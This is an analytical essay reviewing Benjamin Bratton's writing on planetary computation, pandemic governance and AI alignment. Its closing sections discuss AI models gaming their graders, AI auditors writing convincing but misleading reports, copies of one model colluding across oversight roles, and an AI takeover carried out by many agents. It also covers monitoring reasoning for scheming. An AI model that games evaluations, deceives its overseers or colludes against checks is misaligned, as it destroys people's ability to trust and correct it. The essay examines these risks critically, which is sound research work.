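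Bratton is right that reliable public services make people freer, but a small group can capture a service that nobody is watching. In 2014, a state-appointed manager had taken over the powers of the elected council in Flint, Michigan. Officials switched the city to a new water source, and lead from the pipes got into the supply. Residents then had to fight to make water a political issue again. Bratton accepts that setting up such services takes politics, but he does not say who could reverse a bad decision about a system that covers the whole planet.

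In *Encountering the Biomachinic Planet*, Storey (2025) also questions the models themselves. Storey agrees that people know the planet as a whole only through computation, and quotes Bratton on the machines' physical toll, but argues that the data are always incomplete and that treating the Earth as one big machine encourages the belief that someone can program it. Storey finds this belief even in *The Ministry for the Future*, Robinson's novel in which worldwide monitoring helps rescue the climate. Storey prefers Solar Protocol, an artwork that sends web traffic to whichever of its small solar-powered servers has energy available. Its community of users can run it, though it could not remove carbon on the scale Bratton has in mind.

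### Society as a population that transmits disease

Bratton expanded the "18 Lessons" essay into *The Revenge of the Real*, which Verso published in 2021. The "real" of the title is the virus, which spread the same way whatever politicians said about it. He calls the pandemic "the largest control experiment in comparative governance history", because many governments faced the same disease at the same time. Ny Tid reports that he thought Taiwan, South Korea and to some extent China had protected people better than Britain or the United States, partly because they had more information about their citizens and used it.

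From this he draws what he calls an epidemiological view of society, which sees a population as bodies that can infect one another. On this view, a person is less a self-contained individual than a node in a network, and has duties to the rest of it. Masks are his main example. In *Agamben WTF, or How Philosophy Failed the Pandemic* (Bratton, 2021), he points out that a stranger's good intentions don't affect whether their breath carries a virus. He calls the resulting morality "the ethics of being an object".

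Governing such a population requires what he calls a sensing layer, the tests, devices and records through which a society learns about its condition. It also requires a "positive biopolitics". The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "biopolitics" for the way modern states came to manage births, illness and death, and many later writers have treated the word as an accusation. Bratton uses it to mean governing biological life in a way that protects it. He argues that no society can avoid governing biological life, so a society that refuses to do it well will still do it, but badly.

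Reviewers found this last point hard to reject. Jake Fremantle, reviewing *The Revenge of the Real* in *Society and Space*, considered it the book's main strength. The comparison between countries is less convincing, because they differed in more than how they were governed. Taiwan is an island, and both Taiwan and South Korea had learned from earlier outbreaks of related viruses. China's record also looked worse after the book came out. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for weeks, and many had trouble getting food even though the city had some of the world's best delivery apps.

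### The dispute with Agamben

Bratton spends much of the book attacking the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who had studied the "state of exception", in which a government suspends ordinary law because of an emergency, for decades. In *Three Notes on the Virus (in sequence)*, Agamben (2020) applied this idea to Italy's first Covid measures. On 26 February 2020 he quoted Italy's National Research Council, which said that most cases were mild and only 4% of patients needed intensive care. The government had nevertheless closed schools and museums, banned gatherings and sealed off towns. Its decree covered any area with one case of unknown origin, a condition loose enough that it could soon apply to the whole country. Agamben thought that governments had got used to ruling by emergency, and that frightened citizens now wanted them to.

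In his notes from March, Agamben wrote that the rules turned everyone into a possible spreader of plague whom others had to avoid, and stopped families from holding funerals for their dead. He concluded that "our society no longer believes in anything but bare life", meaning biological survival without the friendships, work and convictions that make it worth having. He also feared that some measures would outlast the emergency and that universities would move their teaching online for good.

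Agamben's medical argument was wrong even by his own figures. Italy had roughly 5,000 intensive-care beds, and if 4% of patients needed one, 125,000 people falling ill at once would have filled them all. His legal argument is stronger, because a vague emergency power is dangerous even when the emergency is real.

Bratton replied scornfully, writing that Agamben had called the virus a hoax and that his essays resembled right-wing conspiracy theories. By July 2021 Agamben was comparing Italy's vaccine pass to the yellow star that the Nazis forced Jews to wear. Bratton also recalled that Agamben's friend Jean-Luc Nancy had responded that he would be dead if he had taken Agamben's advice against a heart transplant. Bratton thought the fault had always been in Agamben's philosophy, which separates bare biological life from life with a social and political form. The division doesn't hold for infection,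 because the same body that sits with friends at a funeral also passes on the virus.

Ill Will's *Marginal Notes* defends Agamben, saying that the essays contain no firm denial that the virus exists. That is true of the March notes, which set aside the question of how serious the disease was, but it is a generous reading of the February essay, which is titled "The Invention of an Epidemic" and refers to an "alleged epidemic".

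Bratton partly answers the remark about bare life, although ArtReview's *'A System to be Managed'* says he has no answer. He calls the belief that life will find a way "a fairy tale of a comfortable class", and the dead cannot enjoy friendship or conviction either. But this does not settle how much of ordinary life people should give up to reduce a risk, because an epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a funeral will cause but not how much it matters to the family.

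### What the reviewers held against the book

Publishers Weekly called *The Revenge of the Real* "dense yet potent", but longer reviews from both the left and the right were often hostile. Their most common complaint was the one Pereira had made. Fremantle could not tell who would govern Bratton's epidemiological society. Everyone in it is a possible cause of infection, but only the experts seem to have a say, and the book does not explain how anyone becomes an expert or who can dismiss one.

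In the Washington Examiner's *The Revenge of the Real is a manual for medical tyranny*, Geoff Shullenberger argued that Bratton recognizes only the populist strongman as an opponent of rule by experts. People can also object to it because they believe citizens should rule themselves. Bratton had discussed democracy in the Palladium interview that January, but by Shullenberger's count the word appears only once in the book. From the left, Damage's *The Covid Blackmail* accused Bratton of turning a temporary emergency into a permanent way of governing, which is very close to what Agamben had feared.

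The sociologist Des Fitzgerald (2022), in *‘Revenge of the Real’*, notes that Paul Rabinow and Nikolas Rose had argued in 2006 that biopolitics need not be bad, and that Roberto Esposito and others had developed positive versions of it. Bratton's book mentions none of this work. Fitzgerald responds to Bratton's advice to read Foucault better by advising him to read the secondary literature.

Fitzgerald's objection about the police is more serious. Bratton writes that "we" could use surveillance technology for better things than racial profiling, but police forces already use it for profiling, and he gives no reason why they would stop. He worries that defunding the police would weaken the state and lead to private security. Fitzgerald recalls that the policing of the Covid rules was often very violent and frightening, and finds no room in the book for legitimate dissent. Bratton had mocked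 his elders' suspicion of all authority as "Boomer Theory", and Fitzgerald called Bratton's alternative "Cop Theory". The label is unfair to the parts of the book about care and preventable deaths. But a government can also use infection-tracing technology to track protesters, and Bratton proposes no court or law to prevent this.

### The end of the Moscow programme

The third Terraforming course was due to run from February to June 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and Strelka posted "NO TO WAR" on social media the same day. Four days later it suspended all its activities. In a statement reproduced in Archinect's *Prominent Russian architectural school Strelka Institute suspends activities* (2022), Strelka said it was "impermissible to carry on business as usual" while people were dying in Ukraine.

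Critics abroad objected that the statement used the term "armed conflict" instead of "war". Even this wording was risky inside Russia. Bratton told The Architect's Newspaper that administrators received threats, that the institute was helping staff leave the country and that some former students were under house arrest. In his own statement, he blamed Vladimir Putin by name and called for "intelligently targeted boycotts". One Moscow architecture editor, who asked to remain anonymous, thought closing was a mistake and that Russians needed cultural institutions more than ever.

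Strelka could work on cities only while the government tolerated it. The park beside the Kremlin is still there, as Bratton's reasoning would predict, but the school could not keep training designers once its staff were in danger for opposing the war. Bratton said its international mission would have to be revived "under a different context". Before the end of 2022 he was directing a new programme, Antikythera, at the Berggruen Institute.

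## Antikythera and Bratton's views on AI

Antikythera grew out of "Planetary Sapience", an essay Bratton published in the magazine *Noema* in 2021, while Strelka was still running. In it, he asked what forms of intelligence a planet needs for its complex life to have a future. *Noema* belongs to the Berggruen Institute, a non-profit with offices in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice. In October 2022 the institute launched Antikythera with Bratton as director and the One Project foundation as partner.

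### The programme and its first studio

Antikythera is named after a Greek device, about 2,200 years old, that divers found in a shipwreck in 1901. Its gears predicted the movements of the sun, moon and planets. In *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation*, an interview with *Noema*'s deputy editor, Bratton treats the device as the origin of computation because it helped people work out where they stood in relation to the heavens. He suggests that sailors may have steered by it, though there is little evidence for this and his main point does not depend on it. He distinguishes instrumental technologies, which change the world as tools, from epistemological ones, such as the telescope, which show people something they could not otherwise have known. He considers computation to be both instrumental and epistemological.

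Antikythera started with five themes. One was synthetic intelligence, Bratton's preferred term for artificially composed intelligent systems because it avoids measuring them only against humans. Another was hemispherical stacks, the rival computing blocs he describes in his later work on *The Stack*. A third, recursive simulations, concerns models that affect what they model, as when a climate forecast leads a government to close power stations. The fourth, synthetic catallaxy, takes its name from an economists' word for the order that arises from exchange, and covers computerised pricing and planning, including prices that account for pollution. The broadest theme, planetary sapience, concerns how the Earth produced minds that can understand it, and what those minds should do next.

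The first studio ran from February to June 2023 in Los Angeles, Mexico City and Seoul, with 12 fully funded researchers. It kept much of Strelka's format, and Nicolay Boyadjiev, who had worked with Bratton in Moscow, became studio and design director. The main change was that the researchers designed software instead of buildings and cities. Bratton's reason was that societies now use software to organise people in space and time, as they once used architecture. Architecture schools had long let people try out ideas no client had commissioned, and he thought software needed the same.

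Christina Lu, Dalena Tran and Connor Cook proposed the Whole Earth Codec, a worldwide AI model. Most large models are trained on public online data, but this one would be trained mainly on ecological data from sensors, with a small share of data about individuals. Another project, Vivarium, would join many small simulated worlds into one platform where people could help train robots and driverless cars before they entered the real world.

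Bratton said the ideal project leaves its makers unsure whether it would be the best or the worst thing in the world if it came true. This is a good rule for thought experiments, since a designer who already knows the answer will not learn much. It is less helpful for deciding whether to build the project. The Whole Earth Codec could warn of a collapsing fishery, but it could also help trawlers find the last fish.

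The programme held a second studio in London in 2024. In 2025 it held an exhibition in Venice and began a peer-reviewed journal and a book series with MIT Press. The series includes *What Is Intelligence?* by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who had taught at Strelka. The journal's articles, as Antikythera lists them, include one on a telescope larger than the Earth and another on a neural network trained on *Finnegans Wake*. Bratton's *Accept All Cookies* collects more than a hundred short entries on the programme's ideas. Antikythera also has a venture arm, Antikythera Diffusion, which it says "seeds and seeks ventures".

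### From the Turing test to a talking chatbot

Bratton had been writing about AI for years before Antikythera. In "Outing A.I.", a 2015 essay for *The New York Times*, he criticised the habit of judging a machine by whether it could pass as a person. Alan Turing, whose test made this idea famous, was gay in a country that punished homosexuality, and Bratton compared requiring a machine to pass as human with the pressure on Turing to pass as straight. He thought machines might teach people how many kinds of thinking there are.

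In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, responded in *Noema* with "The Model Is the Message". Bratton later summed up their view by saying that the intelligence was not quite what Lemoine thought it was, but "not quite not" that either. They wanted new words for what such a system does, since "mind" and "mere statistics" both describe it badly.

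This middle position has an advantage over the two usual ones because it lets people study how a chatbot draws inferences without first settling whether it feels anything. But sentience matters for its own sake, because a being that can suffer has claims on others. New vocabulary may clarify the question of whether a chatbot is sentient, but the question still needs an answer.

### "After Alignment"

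Bratton set out his position most fully in "After Alignment", a lecture he gave in London in 2023, just after the first studio finished. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. According to the text published by Antikythera, he began with two opposing popular complaints. Many critics who speak for AI ethics say that AI simply reflects society, including its prejudices and its unequal economy. Many people who worry about alignment say that AI is dangerous because it is so unlike us. Bratton admitted that this was a "cartoon binary" that fitted popular versions of the two fields better than the serious research.

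Bratton allowed that both complaints could be true, but only if people rethought what alignment means. The contradiction is easier to resolve than he made it sound. A hiring program can learn a bias against women from old personnel records, and it can also find a way to raise its score that no human recruiter would have thought of. The program resembles people in the first case and differs from them in the second, and it can do harm in both.

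Bratton mainly criticized what he calls Reflectionism, the belief that AI reflects, or should reflect, human beings or human society. He traced this belief to a misuse of the Turing test. Turing had proposed that convincingly imitating a human was enough to show that a machine was intelligent. Later readers treated such imitation as a requirement, so a machine that reasoned well in an unfamiliar way would fail.

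Bratton objects that people who look only for themselves in AI will miss what is new. He took the term "epistemic overhang" from three of the studio's researchers, who used it for things an AI can discover but human science has trouble absorbing. He also gave an example from vision research, where studies of how AI systems find the edges of objects in images had led scientists to look for a similar, previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain. In this case AI does resemble humans, but in a way its makers had neither planned nor known about.

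Bratton concluded that alignment has to run in both directions, with AI adapting to what is wise in human culture and culture adapting to what AI reveals. His precedent was Copernicus's finding that the Earth orbits the sun, which is true whether or not it suits anyone's traditions. The societies that adjusted to this fact were better off.

The comparison works for discoveries that people can check. Astronomers who doubted Galileo could look through their own telescopes. But suppose a model recommends shorter prison sentences for some crimes and longer ones for others because of patterns that no criminologist can follow. Nobody could tell whether the recommendations reflect a discovery or a mistake. Even if the patterns are real, they do not determine what a just sentence is. The largest gap in the argument is that Bratton's lecture gives no way to decide which of an AI's findings a society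 should adapt to.

The lecture was less hostile to alignment research than its title suggests. Bratton called ethics and alignment together "necessary but insufficient". He credited alignment researchers with important technical work and said that AI ethics had surely prevented many horrible things. He accepted alignment as a tactic for making a system do what its users intend, but not as the long-term guide to what machine intelligence should become. He also thought the case for existential risk was possibly very sensible and deserved a better public hearing. He was less sympathetic to that spring's open letters asking for a pause in AI development, because there was no button to press and nobody in charge of it.

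### The *Science* article

Bratton has been a visiting researcher in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group since 2024, and Google executives are among his co-authors on recent AI work. Google sells AI systems, so it stands to gain if people see a world full of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as desirable and governable. This is a reason to check the arguments in that work carefully where they favour rapid adoption, though it does not make them wrong.

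The best known of these works is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. In it, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far exceeds humanity. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, and language let each generation build on the last without rediscovering everything. In their example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy, because the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to be social too, coming from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

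Their evidence about AI comes from an earlier study, Kim, Lai and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote without Bratton. The researchers gave more than 8,000 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer, and to ordinary chat models for comparison. The reasoning models' working read much more like a discussion, with questions, objections, changes of viewpoint and reconciliations.

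To test whether this style helped, the researchers took a smaller DeepSeek model and strengthened an internal feature associated with conversational surprise, as when a speaker says "oh!". Its accuracy on an arithmetic game in which players combine numbers to reach a target rose from about 27% to about 55%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model only for correct answers, and it still became more conversational.

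The arithmetic result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw accuracy change. It does not show that a model contains a society, since a single writer can produce several voices, as Plato did in his dialogues. Bratton writes in *Agentworld*, a long research brief from 2026, that a model's visible reasoning is not a transcript of the activity that produces its answer. The experiments also measured accuracy rather than honesty, and a model that argues with itself may be better at finding ways to cheat as well as at arithmetic.

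The article describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and say it cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment instead, which would govern many AI agents through roles, rules and mutual checks, as courts and markets govern people. A court depends on the roles of judge, lawyer and juror more than on the particular people who fill them. Humans would hold some of the roles in the proposed system, and AIs would hold others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether the government's risk scores were constitutional.

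There are good reasons for the proposal. Regulators already struggle to follow automated trading, and Evans and colleagues are right that a few business graduates with spreadsheets will not catch AI systems that collude. Agents can also produce a bad result together even when each one behaves well. For example, a thousand honest purchasing agents could rush to buy the same scarce medicine and leave a hospital with none.

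But the argument about scale justifies adding institutions to training, not replacing training with them. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so a billion agents do not each need separate training. However, nobody can supervise how the copies behave together by checking one conversation at a time.

### Agentworld and the DeepMind essay

In *Agentworld*, Bratton asks readers to imagine 8 billion people living among 800 billion or more artificial minds with human-level ability, and to consider what "society" would then mean. He expects most communication to be between agents. People would set values and make long-range judgments while machines did most of the thinking.

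The brief includes an experiment in which a group of AI agents, working together on a chat server, wrote a glossary of what it is like to be an agent. No human edited the entries. "Session-death" is the agents' term for the complete break when a conversation ends. Bratton values the glossary as a description of a non-human way of thinking, but notes that it does not prove the agents have the experiences it describes.

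It may also be evidence for the view he rejects, because agents trained on human books had produced a variation on a human book. One entry, "prompt thrownness", adapts a term from Martin Heidegger, a philosopher whom Bratton accused in 2023 of getting technology backwards. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) introduces an essay by Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi that treats AI as a "condensate of human culture" which people can use in new ways. On this account, AI can be surprising even though it is made from human culture. Bratton comes close to agreeing in his own article in *Science*, which describes language models as compressed human communication. He can still object to treating AI as only a mirror, but its human sources explain more about it than he allowed in 2023.

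In *Agentworld*, Bratton goes further on alignment than he did in "After Alignment". He now calls alignment "a co-evolutionary outcome of contact" and says that deep and rapid adoption serves it better than coordination from above. Among other changes, he recommends finding problems by encountering them instead of trying to predict and prevent them. Diffusionism is his name for the related belief that cheap and widespread machine intelligence will be disruptive but do far more good than harm. Antikythera's brief *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular* explains this belief and rates the probability of "weird" as high and that of "doom" as low.

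There is a reasonable case for learning through use. Nobody predicted most of the ways people use the internet, and rules written in advance often deal with the wrong problem. A hospital that tries an AI system on a small scale may learn more about its faults than a committee could. This works when the faults show up early and the hospital can switch the system off.

In September 2026 Bratton published a further version of the argument with Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The DeepMind Institute published it eight days after Google launched the institute as a forum for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest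 that it may arrive as a society of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. The *Science* article had called the idea of a single great mind almost certainly wrong, while the new essay says only that AGI may come another way. The essay also gives more attention to how people combine models, memories and tools.

Mark Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, quotes the essay's claim that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a group fills a role (*Agent networks*, 2026). Neely agrees about performance but disagrees about accountability, because a named person has to answer for the system when it does something nobody intended. In the courts, for example, a judge who takes bribes can personally go to prison.

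### Could agents game the institutions too?

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI by human feedback, is much more pessimistic about the state of AI. The *Science* article cites his 2017 paper as its source for that training method. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

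If this is right, institutional alignment has the same problem. Developers also trained the AI that audits a company's hiring, and they rewarded it for reports that looked thorough to graders, so it may have learned to write convincing reports. Any AI that checks its work could have the same fault. Human auditors cheat too, but they work slowly, disagree with one another and fear losing their licences.

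The comparison with the American constitution has a similar problem. The framers set the branches of government against each other because they assumed officials in each would defend their own power. Copies of one model may have no such rivalry. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, proposes thinking of AI instances that act together as an organisation, and asks how many separate parties a population of them contains. If the prosecutor, the judge and the jury all run on the same model, they might count as one party. A takeover would then not need the single giant mind that Bratton thinks unlikely, since many ordinary agents could carry it out together.

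Bratton acknowledges part of this danger in *Agentworld*. He writes that agents which share too much may look stable just before they all fail together, and that an agent's motives can drift while its behaviour still looks predictable. He also concedes that agents may work too fast, and at too large a scale, for people to check individual decisions. He proposes using a variety of agents that reason in compatible ways but hold different models of the world. This would help against honest errors, which different systems are less likely to share, but it would help less if similar training had taught all the systems that deceiving their evaluators gets rewarded.

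Other writers who think about whole populations of agents still treat individual training as central. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish. Well-behaved agents could lose out to badly behaved ones in the same way, so Bariach and Law want much more work on the rules and incentives of the environment. But they call the training of safe agents essential and still unsolved. They also point out that agents lack the norms, reputation and law that restrain people. Institutional alignment would have to create these restraints.

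It is also unclear who would create them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Bratton described something similar in *The Stack*, where platforms set rules for their users without being answerable to them as citizens. Google would probably be one of those platforms. An audit by a government's AI means little if the government rents that AI from the company being audited.

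Even at Google, not everyone looks to institutions first. In another essay published by the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. An AI court or auditor would need something similar, because outsiders cannot trust its verdicts if they cannot tell what it is trying to do. Bratton's plan to find problems by encountering them depends on this even more. People can correct a biased hiring system after it has done some damage, but they might not be able to correct anything if AI systems took control.
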